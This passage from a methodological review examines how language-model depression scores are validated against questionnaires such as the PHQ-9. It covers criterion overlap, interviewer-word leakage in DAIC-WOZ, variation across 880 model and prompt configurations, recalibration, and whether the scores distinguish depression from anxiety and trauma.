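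A drug company, however, may want to check hundreds of interviewers, and a clinic may want to save a second clinician's time. Mirror evaluations are the right test for these uses, as long as the model is accurate enough. Fodor and colleagues' model was not accurate enough to check interviewers, since it found few of the interviews that reviewers had marked as faulty.

### Same answers, same questions or same subject

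Li and colleagues describe mirror evaluations in two ways that don't quite match. Their written definition counts an evaluation as mirror if the questions that prompted the text correspond to the symptoms in the criterion. Their diagram shows the model's score and the clinician's both coming from a single interview. Only the setup in the diagram guarantees that the two scores share mistakes.

Li and colleagues class the essays that Ganesan and colleagues gave GPT-4 as mirror, but the PHQ-9 totals came from separate answers. The essay question covered the same subject and the same two weeks as the PHQ-9, and participants completed both in one sitting. This could still raise the correlation of 0.70, but it is weaker overlap than scoring the same answers twice. Li and colleagues also say that participants filled in the PHQ-9 before writing, but they wrote the essays first.

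A rough adjustment for the range of severity also suggests that the essays had no great advantage. PHQ-9 totals had a standard deviation of 4.8 points among Li and colleagues' students and 7.6 among the essay writers. GPT-4 Turbo's scores for the students' life histories correlated at 0.55 with their PHQ-9 totals. By the formula used earlier for samples with different spreads, that correlation would rise to about 0.72 if the students had varied as much as the essay writers. This estimate extrapolates far from 110 people with few symptoms, but it does not suggest that asking directly about depression inflated the essay result.

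People can also answer the same questions twice. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, had 132 adults complete the PHQ-9 both on a form and with a chatbot that asked and explained the questions. The intraclass correlation between the two totals was 0.91. The two scores come from separate answers, so a mistake on the form won't necessarily affect the chatbot's score. But someone who plays down her symptoms will probably do so both times. The result shows that the chatbot can substitute for the form, but not that the PHQ-9 measures depression.

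A stricter test compares the chatbot's scores with a measure other than the questionnaire that supplied its questions. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, a chatbot asked questions from a short version of the Beck inventory, and the researchers compared its scores with PHQ-9 scores and with diagnoses.

It can be hard to tell how much a text and its criterion overlap. In *Conversational assessment using artificial intelligence is as clinically useful as depression scales* (Weisenburger, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2024), 393 adults talked to a bot in an app made by Aiberry and filled in a depression questionnaire. A model predicted their questionnaire scores from these conversations, with a correlation of 0.73 and an average error of 3.3 points.

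According to Li and colleagues, the bot asked the PHQ-9's own questions and the criterion was the PHQ-9. If so, 0.73 is unimpressive, since when people repeat the questionnaire within two weeks, their two scores correlate at about 0.85. But the technology news site GeekWire describes a looser chat of three to five minutes, with questions such as how the user has been feeling lately. If the bot asked broad questions like that, 0.73 would be more comparable to the essay result. A different Aiberry study, whose registration appears in MedPath's *Aiberry AI Mental Health Screening Platform*, used a self-report version of the QIDS as its criterion.

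Weisenburger and colleagues also report that 90% of the predictions agreed either with the questionnaire or, where the two clearly differed, with clinicians who did not know which score was which. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the questionnaire could do equally well by the same rule. If the app and the questionnaire agree for 80% of people, and the clinicians side with each in half of the remaining cases, both get 90%. The clinicians also reviewed only the disagreements, so any mistake that the app and the questionnaire shared counted as a success.

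The UT Austin News press release *AI App Proves Equal to Standard Mental Health Questionnaires in Assessing Depression* (2024) overstates the evidence, because a correlation of 0.73 with a questionnaire can't establish that the app is as good as the questionnaire. According to the release, the app also analyses audio and video as well as words, so the result may not reflect language alone.

This table arranges the evaluations roughly from most to least overlap:

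| Text | Criterion | What they share | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Score from that interview | The answers | 0.90 | Li and colleagues |
| PHQ-9 with a chatbot | PHQ-9 on a form | The questions | 0.91 (intraclass) | Guo and colleagues |
| Interview with a bot | Depression questionnaire | Possibly the questions | 0.73 | Weisenburger and colleagues |
| Essay about depression | PHQ-9 | The subject, period and sitting | 0.70 | Ganesan and colleagues |
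| Life history | Structured interview | The sitting and some topics | 0.57 | Li and colleagues |

Even the life histories were not fully separate from the criterion, because the interviewers asked about sleep, appetite and mental health minutes before asking about depression. To check whether the questions about sleep and appetite explained the results, Li and colleagues recalculated the correlations, leaving out one symptom at a time. Leaving out appetite made almost no difference, and leaving out sleep lowered the correlation by about 0.04.

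This check removes the sleep item from the total but leaves the student's remarks about sleep in the transcript. The models evidently used those remarks to judge other symptoms, because the question about sleep quality was their main source for judging fatigue. A better check would delete the answers about sleep and appetite and run the models again.

### What an interviewer's questions give away

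An interviewer's side of the conversation can also reveal who is depressed, because interviewers react to what they hear. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained models on the well-known interviews with the animated interviewer Ellie. Some models read only the participants' words, and others read only Ellie's. Converted from the published accuracy scores, these are the numbers of people each model classified correctly out of 35, of whom 12 were depressed:

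| Model | Participant's words only | Ellie's words only |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network, which links interviews to the words in them | 30 | 31 |
| Longformer, an older language model for long texts | 26 | 30 |

Labelling everyone as not depressed would have been right for 23 participants. The graph network classified only one more person correctly with Ellie's words than with the participants' answers, so the result doesn't show that her questions are more informative. Still, a model could do this well without reading anything the participants said.

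Ellie's hidden operator chose from 191 fixed prompts. Participants who said a doctor had diagnosed them with depression tended to get follow-up questions, such as whether they still went to therapy. In one interview, the graph network based its decision on only four of Ellie's questions. It did not use her question about whether the participant had ever been diagnosed, presumably because she also asked this of people who weren't depressed. When the Longformer was given only the second half of Ellie's side, where most of the personal questions come, it did as well as with the whole interview.

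This differs from scoring the same answers twice, because the criterion in DAIC-WOZ is a questionnaire that participants filled in themselves. Being in therapy is also evidence about someone's mental health. But a model that relies on follow-up questions about treatment will tend to miss a depressed person who has never sought help, and it may fail altogether with an interviewer who asks different questions.

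Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, looked for the same problem in two more collections. The effect was strongest in Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 others, although the interviewers had been told to say as little as possible. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Longformer scored 0.98 with the interviewers' words and 0.79 with the participants'.

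It is not clear what made the depressed participants identifiable in the Italian interviews. The interviewers may have known who the patients were and spoken to them differently. Errors in the transcripts, which were produced by speech-recognition software, could also have contributed. In one American interview transcribed by the same software, the interviewer's lines include "Thanks for watching!", which the software probably added.

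Results for new people were less consistent. On 47 further DAIC-WOZ interviews, the graph network's score fell from 0.88 to 0.62 with Ellie's words and from 0.85 to 0.59 with the participants' words. The Longformer did worse with Ellie's words (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68). These results suggest that the size of the bias depends on the dataset and the type of model, although Watawana and colleagues call the bias consistent across both. They also suggest that the earlier scores were too high for both speakers' words.

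A language model that only receives instructions hasn't learned Ellie's habits from hundreds of scored interviews, so it is less likely to depend on them. It can still draw conclusions from a question such as "Do you still go to therapy now?" The problem may be worse when a clinician does the interview. A clinician who suspects depression is likely to ask more about it and then give a higher rating, so the transcript can reflect the clinician's opinion as well as the patient's symptoms. Researchers can delete the interviewer's words, but in a yes-or-no interview that would leave only a list of answers.

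Another option is to delete the part of the conversation that produced the criterion. Karlin, Henry and colleagues did this in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (2025), using recorded calls in which case managers asked members of an American health plan the PHQ-9 questions. Annotators marked and removed the PHQ-9 passages before a model scored the rest from the words and the sound of the voice.

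For 671 calls whose scores the modellers hadn't seen, the concordance correlation was 0.54. An offset between predicted and actual scores lowers this statistic but not the Pearson correlation, which must therefore have been at least as high. The average error was 4.1 points, compared with about 4.8 for predicting the average score every time. Some authors work for Ellipsis Health, which makes the model.

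Removing the questionnaire still left traces of its answers, because the part of the model that analysed words received the case manager's other remarks. A case manager who has just heard someone report feeling hopeless nearly every day will probably talk differently for the rest of the call.

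## How far the score depends on the model and the prompt

Most of the correlations so far each come from a single configuration, and researchers could reasonably have chosen another. Lin scored the same interviews in 880 ways to test how much the choice matters. The scores varied more with the choice of model than with the person interviewed. Configurations that ranked people about equally well often differed in which people reached the cut-off for depression.

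### 880 ways to score an interview

Lin used the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews, whose participants had filled in the PHQ-8 beforehand, and combined these choices:

- 11 openly available models, with 1.2 to 21 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).
- Two versions of the transcript, with the participant's words only or the whole conversation.
- Five wordings. They told the model to complete the questionnaire for the participant, to rate as an experienced psychiatrist, to count only symptoms the participant explicitly reported, to answer as if it were the participant, or to use every cue, including tone and avoidance.
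- Four answer formats. The model rated each symptom with a digit from 0 to 3, with a letter from A to D, or with the same letters in reverse order, or it gave a single total from 0 to 24.
- Two scoring rules, which used either the most likely answer or the expected value.

With five wordings, four formats and two scoring rules, there are 40 combinations. Multiplying by two transcripts and 11 models gives 880.

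Lin fixed the main analysis before repeating it once on 86 new interviews from E-DAIC, and the main results held. Software ran these interviews without a hidden operator, and speech recognition produced the transcripts. The figures below are for the first 189 interviews unless stated otherwise. The analyses of who gets selected and of recalibration are exploratory because Lin added them after seeing both sets of results.

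One participant had a PHQ-8 total of 5, below the cut-off of 10, but half of the 880 configurations gave this person a score of 10 or more. No participant got the same decision from every configuration. For 91% of participants, at least a fifth of the configurations gave a different decision from the rest.

### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory is a method for finding out where differences between scores come from. Researchers have long used it for human raters. Suppose two models estimate PHQ-8 totals for two people:

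| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Ben | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 11 | 8.5 |

The variance of the four scores is 8.75, and it splits into three parts:

1. Ana's and Ben's averages are each 1.5 points from the overall average of 8.5. Differences between people therefore contribute 1.5², or 2.25.
2. The models' averages are each 2.5 points from 8.5, so differences between models contribute 6.25.
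3. Adding the two effects predicts 4.5 for Ana with Model 1 (8.5 − 1.5 − 2.5), but her score is 4. All four predictions miss by half a point, which leaves 0.25. This is the interaction between person and model, and it arises because the models disagree slightly about how far apart Ana and Ben are.

Differences between the models account for 71% of the variance in scores, differences between the people for 26%, and the interaction between model and person for 3%. Both models score Ben higher than Ana, but at a cut-off of 10, Model 1 flags neither of them and Model 2 flags both.

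A full analysis also corrects for having only a sample of people and models. Lin carried one out on the 330 configurations that added up expected scores for the eight symptoms:

| Source of variance | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% | Some models score everyone higher |
| Model and format together | 15.8% | A format raises one model's scores more than another's |
| Person | 10.5% | Some people score higher on average across configurations |
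| Person and model together | 8.1% | Models disagree about how people compare |
| Wording | 7.7% | Some wordings raise everyone's score |
| Format | 5.9% | Some formats raise everyone's score |
| Model and wording together | 4.2% | A wording affects some models more than others |
| Model, wording and format together | 3.0% | The effect of a wording depends on both model and format |
| Other combinations involving the person | 12.8% | Other disagreements about how people compare |
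| Everything else | 2.0% | Other effects on everyone's score |

Model choice therefore explained almost three times as much variance as stable differences between people. In the new interviews, the shares were 26.2% and 13.0%, a ratio of about two. The ratio ranged from 1.9 to 6.3 when Lin left out each developer's models in turn.

The scores were still informative about depression, even though differences between people accounted for only a small share of their variation. When Lin averaged each participant's scores over all 330 configurations, the averages explained 53% of the variance in PHQ-8 totals, a correlation of about 0.73. But the stable differences between people had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, compared with 5.4 points for PHQ-8 totals in the 145 DAIC-WOZ interviews that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used. The models tended to put people in roughly the right order but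 much too close together, so even a modest shift in everyone's score could move many of them across the cut-off.

The theory turns these shares into two kinds of reliability:

reliability of the ranking = P / (P + I)

reliability of the score itself = P / (P + I + C)

P is the variance due to stable differences between people, I is the variance due to all interactions involving the person, and C is the variance due to the configuration alone. For one configuration, the first ratio is 10.5/31.4, or about a third. This is roughly the correlation to expect between two configurations chosen at random. The second ratio is only 0.11. Averaging over all 11 models, five wordings, three formats and both transcripts would raise the ratios to 0.85 and 0.55.

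Studies often report how well repeated runs of one configuration agree, which leaves out most of the variation between prompts and models. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows this with simulated ratings of English learners' writing. Repeated runs of one configuration agreed at about 0.93, but the reliability of its ranking was only 0.74 when variation across other acceptable prompts and models was included. Running it five times raised the reliability to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models gave 0.88. These numbers are illustrative, but in real data too, repeating one prompt can't show what a different prompt would have produced.

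Kishore also notes that researchers who will only ever use one set of models can treat disagreements between those models as part of the measure. The resulting reliability will be higher, but it will apply only to that set.

### The same AUC, different decisions

The AUC for identifying people with a PHQ-8 total of 10 or more ranged from 0.34 to 0.88 across the 880 configurations, with a median of 0.75. It depends only on the order of the scores, so an offset doesn't affect it. Lin illustrates the consequences with typical configurations of two models, applied to 100 people of whom 30 have a total of at least 10:

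| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged | 16 | 29 |
| Wrongly flagged | 8 | 51 |
| Missed | 14 | 1 |

A clinic using the first model would miss almost half of the people who needed follow-up, while one using the second would follow up most of the people who didn't need it. Lin chose this pair because it showed the largest gap between typical configurations with nearly equal AUCs. Among all configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70, pairs with AUCs within 0.02 of each other typically differed by 28 percentage points in the share of people they flagged.

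The offset explained 91% of the variation in how many people a configuration flagged. Near the middle of the range, a configuration flagged about 13 more people per 100 for each extra point of overrating. This relationship is partly automatic, because both figures come from the same scores. Even so, it shows that an offset, which Vail and colleagues would call poor calibration, can greatly change how many people a clinic flags when it applies a cut-off.

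To measure disagreement about individuals, Lin calculated how often two randomly chosen configurations would make different decisions about the same person. If a share p of the configurations flags that person, the chance is about:

2 × p × (1 − p)

The disagreement rate can't go much above 50%, which is how often two coin tosses differ. It averaged 40% for the 540 configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70. Disagreement extended beyond borderline cases, since these configurations flagged people with a PHQ-8 total of 4 or less 35% of the time.

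The disagreement rate depends on which configurations count as reasonable. Lin also looked at 44 conservative ones, which used the questionnaire's own instruction or the psychiatrist wording, asked for digits and added up expected values. Pairs of these disagreed 31% of the time. Disagreement fell to 12% among the 75 configurations whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70. But Lin picked those 75 using the same participants' questionnaires, and a clinic would have to collect its own questionnaires to identify them.

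No clinician rated these transcripts, so it isn't known how often two clinicians would have disagreed. In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians would have disagreed about major depression in roughly 30% of patients. But those clinicians interviewed the patients separately, whereas every configuration worked from the same interview.

### How many people and which people

Two configurations can disagree because one flags more people than the other, or because they flag different people. If one flags 24 people in 100 and the other flags 80, they must disagree about at least 56. They disagree about exactly 56 if the stricter one's 24 are all among the other's 80. If two of the 24 are not, the disagreement rises to 60. In general:

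disagreement = difference in share flagged + 2 × smaller one-sided disagreement

For each pair of configurations, the one-sided disagreements are the share of people whom only the first flags and the share whom only the second flags. Among configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70, 38 points of the 40% disagreement came from one configuration flagging more people than the other, and about 2 points came from the two flagging different people.

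This makes the rankings look more alike than they are. A lenient configuration flags nearly everyone, so it includes the people a stricter one flags even if it ranks participants differently. Lin therefore had each configuration select its 57 highest scorers, matching the number of participants with a PHQ-8 total of at least 10. Two configurations still classified 18% of participants differently, and 30% of the people selected by one were not selected by the other. When each selected only its top tenth, that share rose to 46%. If a clinic had a fixed number of appointments, changing the configuration would change who received many of them.

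The selections differed from those based on the PHQ-8 for 24% of participants, more than they differed from one another. Similarly, GPT-4 and the two psychology experts agreed more closely with each other than with the people who wrote the essays.

By comparing configurations that were identical except for one choice, Lin could see which choices mattered most. These are median shares of participants whose decision changed:

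| Choice changed | At the cut-off of 10 | When both select equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | 35% | 25% |
| One overall total instead of a sum of items | 24% | 15% |
| Unmentioned symptoms rated as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Answer letters reversed | 20% | 21% |
| Letters instead of digits | 13% | 15% |
| Whole conversation instead of participant's words | 11% | 17% |
| Psychiatrist wording | 7% | 8% |

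Reversing the answer letters, so that A means "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", moved the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, and by 85 for one model. This reversal doesn't change the task, unlike telling a model to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent. The median AUC was 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters and 0.66 with reversed letters.

Small models may favour certain letters when answering multiple-choice questions. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports that multiple-choice formats affect a model's judgement of how urgently a patient needs care mainly when it selects an answer. In one 4-billion-parameter model, the effect depended on which letter stood for which answer. Asking for digits instead of letters seems safer, at least with small models.

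Even the software that runs a model can change its decisions. When Lin ran a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B in a different program, a median of 21% of decisions changed. Switching from manual to automatic transcripts usually changed only 5% of decisions, though it changed 37% in one configuration.

The choice of configuration can also change conclusions about groups. Women's PHQ-8 totals were 0.20 standard deviations higher than men's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 16% of configurations scored men higher, and 14% found a statistically significant difference between the sexes. A difference this small can change direction even when the scores are fairly accurate. But researchers who used only one configuration could not tell whether it was among the 14%.

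### Recalibrating with 40 people

Since offsets cause so much of the disagreement, a clinic could ask some of its own patients to fill in the PHQ-8 and adjust the model's cut-off to fit. Lin tested this in four steps, averaging the results over 200 random draws:

1. Draw 40 participants at random and use their PHQ-8 totals.
2. Keep the configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 among those 40.
3. Use the 40 totals to adjust each configuration's scores or cut-off.
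4. Test the decisions on the other 149 participants.

The results depended on the method of adjustment. Sensitivity and specificity are medians across configurations:

| Adjustment | Disagreement | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Subtract the average offset | 18% | 75% | 39% | 92% |
| Fit a straight line to the PHQ-8 | 16% | 75% | 42% | 91% |
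| Flag the same share as the PHQ-8 does | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Keep at least 80% of those with a total of 10 or more | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

Matching the share of participants flagged halved the disagreement and raised accuracy from 61% to 75% in the first set of interviews. In the new interviews, accuracy rose from 59% to 75%. These gains are large, but flagging nobody in the first set would have been about 70% accurate, because about 70% of its participants had a PHQ-8 total below 10. The adjusted configurations also missed nearly half of the participants who scored 10 or above. The last method missed far fewer of them but wrongly flagged about a third of those who scored below 10.

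After the cut-offs were adjusted, about one person in five still got different decisions from different configurations. Adjusting a cut-off changes how many people a configuration flags but not how it ranks them, so this disagreement is close to the 18% found when configurations flagged equal numbers of people. Collecting 80 questionnaires instead of 40 didn't reduce the disagreement.

An adjustment based on one set of interviews may not work on another. When Lin subtracted the offsets measured in the first interviews from scores for the new ones, the median share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% of new participants who had a PHQ-8 total of at least 10. Cut-offs chosen to match the share flagged came closer, flagging 37%. Both sets of interviews came from the same laboratory, so a change of clinic could cause larger problems.

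A majority vote among the adjusted configurations was right for 78% of participants, compared with 75% for a single configuration. Accuracy rose to 86% when Lin excluded participants on whom fewer than 80% of the configurations agreed. But this excluded almost half of the people with a PHQ-8 total of 10 or more, and someone would still have to assess them.

A clinic that only wants to know how common depression is may not need the model. Lin estimated the share of participants with a total of at least 10, first from the 40 questionnaires alone and then from the questionnaires combined with a model's decisions. Both approaches gave 95% intervals 25 to 27 percentage points wide.

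### Checks that need no questionnaire

Cronbach's alpha, which researchers often report as evidence that a model's scores are sound, had almost no correlation with AUC across configurations in Lin's study (0.02 in the first interviews and −0.06 in the new ones), even though the median alpha was 0.91. Like GPT-4's nine scores for each essay, item scores can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Alpha was somewhat more useful for comparing configurations of the same model, with a median correlation with AUC of 0.51 in the first interviews and 0.34 in the new ones.

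Stability under rewording was a better predictor of accuracy. Lin correlated each configuration's scores with those from the same model and format under the other four wordings. The configurations whose scores changed least tended to be the most accurate. The correlation between stability and accuracy was 0.71 in the first interviews and 0.67 in the new ones.

This check is better at identifying bad configurations than at finding the best one. In the new interviews, Lin picked each model's most stable configuration and compared it with a plain default that used the questionnaire's own wording, digits and expected values. The most stable configuration had the higher AUC for only 5 of the 11 models. Most of its advantage over a model's typical configuration came from avoiding letters.

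A model may give nearly the same scores each time it repeats a task but different scores when the prompt is reworded. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.93 between repeated answers to the same prompt. Across different wordings, however, the differences between human and model ratings had an average correlation of only 0.53.

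### Larger and newer models

The interviews' licence required Lin to run the models on a local computer, which ruled out the largest ones. The models also answered without first writing out any reasoning. Lin deliberately tested a broad range of configurations, including some that few researchers would choose, such as reversed letters and a model with only 1.2 billion parameters. All of this probably makes the configurations look more different than they would in a careful study with a leading model.

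Larger models did rank people better in Lin's study, but their decisions still varied a great deal:

| Model | Parameters | Median AUC | Median share flagged | Range over its 80 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 0.61 | 99% | 0–100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.84 | 24% | 0–68% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14.8 billion | 0.85 | 33% | 1–82% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 21 billion | 0.81 | 14% | 0–46% |

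Research with newer models suggests that the problem is smaller but has not gone away. Chen asked Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a smaller model to label the severity of depression in Reddit posts. When the models answered directly, they rated 47% to 77% of posts higher than the human labels. When the two larger models reasoned first, they overrated only 18% to 24% of posts in one collection, but still 54% in the other. In the first of these collections, however, DeepSeek underrated 42 of the 56 severe posts when it reasoned, compared with 16 when it answered directly.

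Changing the prompt's wording affected DeepSeek's scores more than its agreement with the labels. With a looser standard for marking a symptom as present, DeepSeek marked 60% more symptoms. After Chen fitted new category thresholds, the weighted kappa was 0.51, compared with 0.53 for the original prompt. Without new thresholds, the extra symptoms would have moved many posts into a higher category.

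Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, found a similar contrast between ranking and decisions. They had commercial models use students' answers to other questionnaires to predict whether the students would reach the cut-off on a depression scale. Replacing a basic prompt with a more detailed one that included four examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's AUC only from 0.81 to 0.83, but raised its macro-F1, which measures the quality of the yes-or-no decisions on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.56 to 0.73. The models received questionnaire scores, not free text, so interviews might give different results.

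A model can make different decisions when given the same prompt again. Yang and colleagues ran the same prompt ten times for each of 2,258 students. GPT-5.4 mini changed its decision at least once for 23.6% of them, and Gemini 3 Flash for 1.5%. The changes mostly affected students close to the cut-off. Setting the temperature to 0 made little difference for GPT-5.4 mini. In Chen's study, a second run changed 15% to 19% of the two larger models' labels when the models reasoned and then chose the label themselves. It changed only 3% to 4% when the models marked symptoms and a fixed rule determined the label.

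To separate the effect of wording from such random variation, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 models each task twice with the same instruction and twice with a reworded one. One task was to rate how well a summary holds together on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same rating 92% of the time when the instruction stayed the same and 74% when it was reworded, compared with 90% and 84% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Agreement fell by an average of 18 percentage points among the 19 models whose repeated ratings were stable enough to judge.

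Most of those changes were by a single point. On a depression questionnaire, one-point changes in different directions would largely cancel out in the total. But if a wording raised all eight PHQ-8 items by a point, the total would rise by 8. No one has yet tested the newest models on clinical interviews with anything like Lin's range of configurations, so it isn't clear whether the changes more often cancel out or add up.

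The effect of rewording also differs between leading models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reworded multiple-choice exam questions without changing their meaning. The most harmful type of rewording lowered accuracy by an average of 5.7 percentage points for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports a similar dependence when models grade other models' answers. The grading model explained 8.7% of the variance in scores and the prompting strategy only 1.2%, but the combination of the two explained a further 5.6%. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore work badly with another.

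The language of the prompt also affects the score. According to *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Qwen3 rated depression as less severe in Chinese than in English versions of the same posts, especially in moderate and severe cases. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was nearly the same in both languages (43% and 45%), so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift.

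Some of this instability may come from the texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 64 prompts on each model and found that the model's answers generally varied more between prompts for texts on which human readers also disagreed. Many DAIC-WOZ interviews give little evidence about particular symptoms, and clinicians might disagree about those symptoms too. To find out how much of the disagreement is specific to language models, researchers would need several clinicians to rate the same transcripts.

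### What one published correlation covers

A correlation of 0.70 between one configuration's scores and the PHQ-9 measures how well that configuration ranked the people in that sample. A similar model may get a similar result. On the same essays, GPT-4 reached 0.70 and GPT-5 reached 0.68. But the 11 models in Lin's study had median AUCs from 0.59 to 0.85, so one model's result can't be generalized to all language models.

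How the researchers chose the configuration also matters. Phi-3.5 mini, another model Lin tested, had an AUC of 0.63 in its typical configuration and 0.81 in its best. Researchers who published only the best of the 80 configurations would greatly overstate the model's usual accuracy. A result from a configuration fixed in advance, or the range across several reasonable ones, would be more informative.

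Scores from two combinations of model and prompt can each correlate at 0.70 with the PHQ-9 but correlate with each other at anything from −0.02 to 1. A clinic therefore can't use the correlation with the PHQ-9 to work out how many of its patients would get a different result if it changed the model or the prompt. It would have to run both combinations on the same patients and compare the decisions.

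## Whether the score is specific to depression and adds information

A correlation of 0.70 with the PHQ-9 does not show that a score measures depression specifically. In Gu and colleagues' essay study, GPT-4's scores for the essays correlated at 0.70 with the PHQ-9, but the 963 participants also filled in the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire, and its totals correlated at 0.82. Judged only by correlation with the PHQ-9, the anxiety questionnaire would be a better measure of depression than GPT-4.

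This is probably because both questionnaires partly measure general distress. If distress fully explained the correlation between them and contributed equally to both, a perfect measure of distress would correlate at about 0.91 (√0.82) with each. A model that judged only how unhappy a writer sounded could therefore reach a correlation of 0.70 without distinguishing depression from anxiety, grief or stress.

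### How well questionnaires separate depression from anxiety

Anxiety and depression questionnaires have similar items. *ALIGNS* (2025) uses a language model to compare questionnaire items by meaning. The average similarity was 0.75 among 31 anxiety items, 0.78 among 35 depression items, and still 0.68 between the two sets. The anxiety item "I felt indecisive" and the depression item "I had trouble making decisions" had a similarity of 0.87.

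People's answers to depression and anxiety questionnaires also overlap. In Gu and colleagues' sample, the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, correlated at 0.82 and 0.85 with two depression questionnaires but at 0.76 with a questionnaire about worry. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the GAD-7 has poor discriminant validity in this sample. A language model's scores can hardly look more specific to depression than the questionnaires that researchers test them against.

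### Two scores from one text

Gu and colleagues trained some models to predict PHQ-9 totals and others to predict GAD-7 totals. When both kinds used everything a person had written or selected about depression and worry, their predictions correlated at 0.93. The questionnaires correlated at 0.82, so the models distinguished depression from anxiety less than the questionnaires did. Gu and colleagues compare this to measuring two conditions with the same questionnaire answers.

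When the depression model used only the depression essay and the anxiety model only the worry essay, the correlation between their scores fell to 0.56, but random error explains most of the fall. When people wrote new essays two weeks later, the two scores correlated with their earlier values at only 0.66 and 0.53. Two measures with those reliabilities can correlate at most about 0.59, so correcting for random error raises the correlation to 0.95 (0.56 divided by 0.59). The same correction gives 0.96 for the two questionnaires. Both corrected figures are somewhat too high because people's moods really did change over the two weeks, but they suggest that separate essays distinguish depression from anxiety about as poorly as the questionnaires do.

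Gu and colleagues also trained models to predict whether someone was more depressed than anxious, measured by putting both questionnaires on the same scale and subtracting the anxiety score from the depression score. Predictions from everything the participants had written or selected correlated at 0.38 with this difference, and predictions from the two essays alone correlated at 0.14. Subtraction removes most of what the questionnaires share but leaves their errors. Based on how consistent people's questionnaire scores were after two weeks, even a perfect predictor could not be expected to exceed a correlation of about 0.44. Against that limit, 0.38 is a respectable result, but the essays alone contained little usable information about which condition was worse.

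### Comparing the correlations directly

A simple test of specificity is to correlate one depression score with both a depression questionnaire and an anxiety questionnaire. Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues did this in a working draft, *From prediction to measurement*, with essays from 500 people who had answered Gu and colleagues' questions. They repeated the test with 411 outpatients at a German university clinic, who had described their problems and how these had developed.

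One method scored the texts with a regression trained on depression questionnaires. A second method, which needed no training, measured how much closer each text was in meaning to the items of the Beck inventory than to statements that the same symptoms were absent.

| Text | Score | Correlation with depression | Correlation with the other condition | Correlation between the two questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
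| Essays about depression | Trained | 0.68 | 0.62 (anxiety) | 0.83 |
| Essays about depression | Similarity to items | 0.64 | 0.59 (anxiety) | 0.83 |
| Patients' accounts | Trained | 0.23 | 0.00 (anxiety) | 0.50 |
| Patients' accounts | Trained | 0.23 | 0.12 (stress) | 0.61 |
| Patients' accounts | Similarity to items | 0.11 | 0.04 (anxiety) | 0.50 |

A score that measured only distress should correlate about equally with depression and anxiety. For the essays, both scores correlated more strongly with depression, by 0.05 or 0.06, a small but statistically significant gap. The gap could hardly have been larger, because depression and anxiety overlap, and even a score that tracked only depression would correlate with anxiety. For the trained score, that indirect correlation would be about 0.56 (its 0.68 correlation with depression × the 0.83 correlation between depression and anxiety), or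 about 0.66 after allowing for random error in the PHQ-9. The observed correlation with anxiety was 0.62, which is consistent with a fairly specific score. However, the test was favourable, since the essays were about depression and the researchers had trained the score on the PHQ-9.

In the outpatients, the trained score was clearly more strongly correlated with depression than with anxiety. But its correlation with depression was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance, so the score was specific to depression but gave little information about it. Plank and colleagues describe the validity of their scores as strong, which fits the results for the essays much better than those for the outpatients.

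The clinic's records allow a more practical test, because all the patients had sought help and many had other disorders. Patients whose main diagnosis was a depressive disorder had trained scores that were on average 0.54 standard deviations higher than the other patients' scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, this difference gives an AUC of about 0.65, far below the AUCs in studies that compare depressed patients with healthy volunteers.

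### Depression and trauma

Lin compared how strongly each of the 880 configurations correlated with the PHQ-8 and with a checklist of post-traumatic stress symptoms. Only 4% correlated significantly more strongly with the PHQ-8, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The finding reveals little about the models, because the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84, which is as high as the correlation between two PHQ-9 totals from the same patients within 48 hours. If a score correlated at 0.50 with the PHQ-8 and was related to trauma symptoms only through that correlation, it would still correlate at 0.42 with the trauma checklist. That difference of 0.08 is barely large enough to detect with 189 participants. Lin therefore draws no conclusion about whether the models can distinguish the two conditions.

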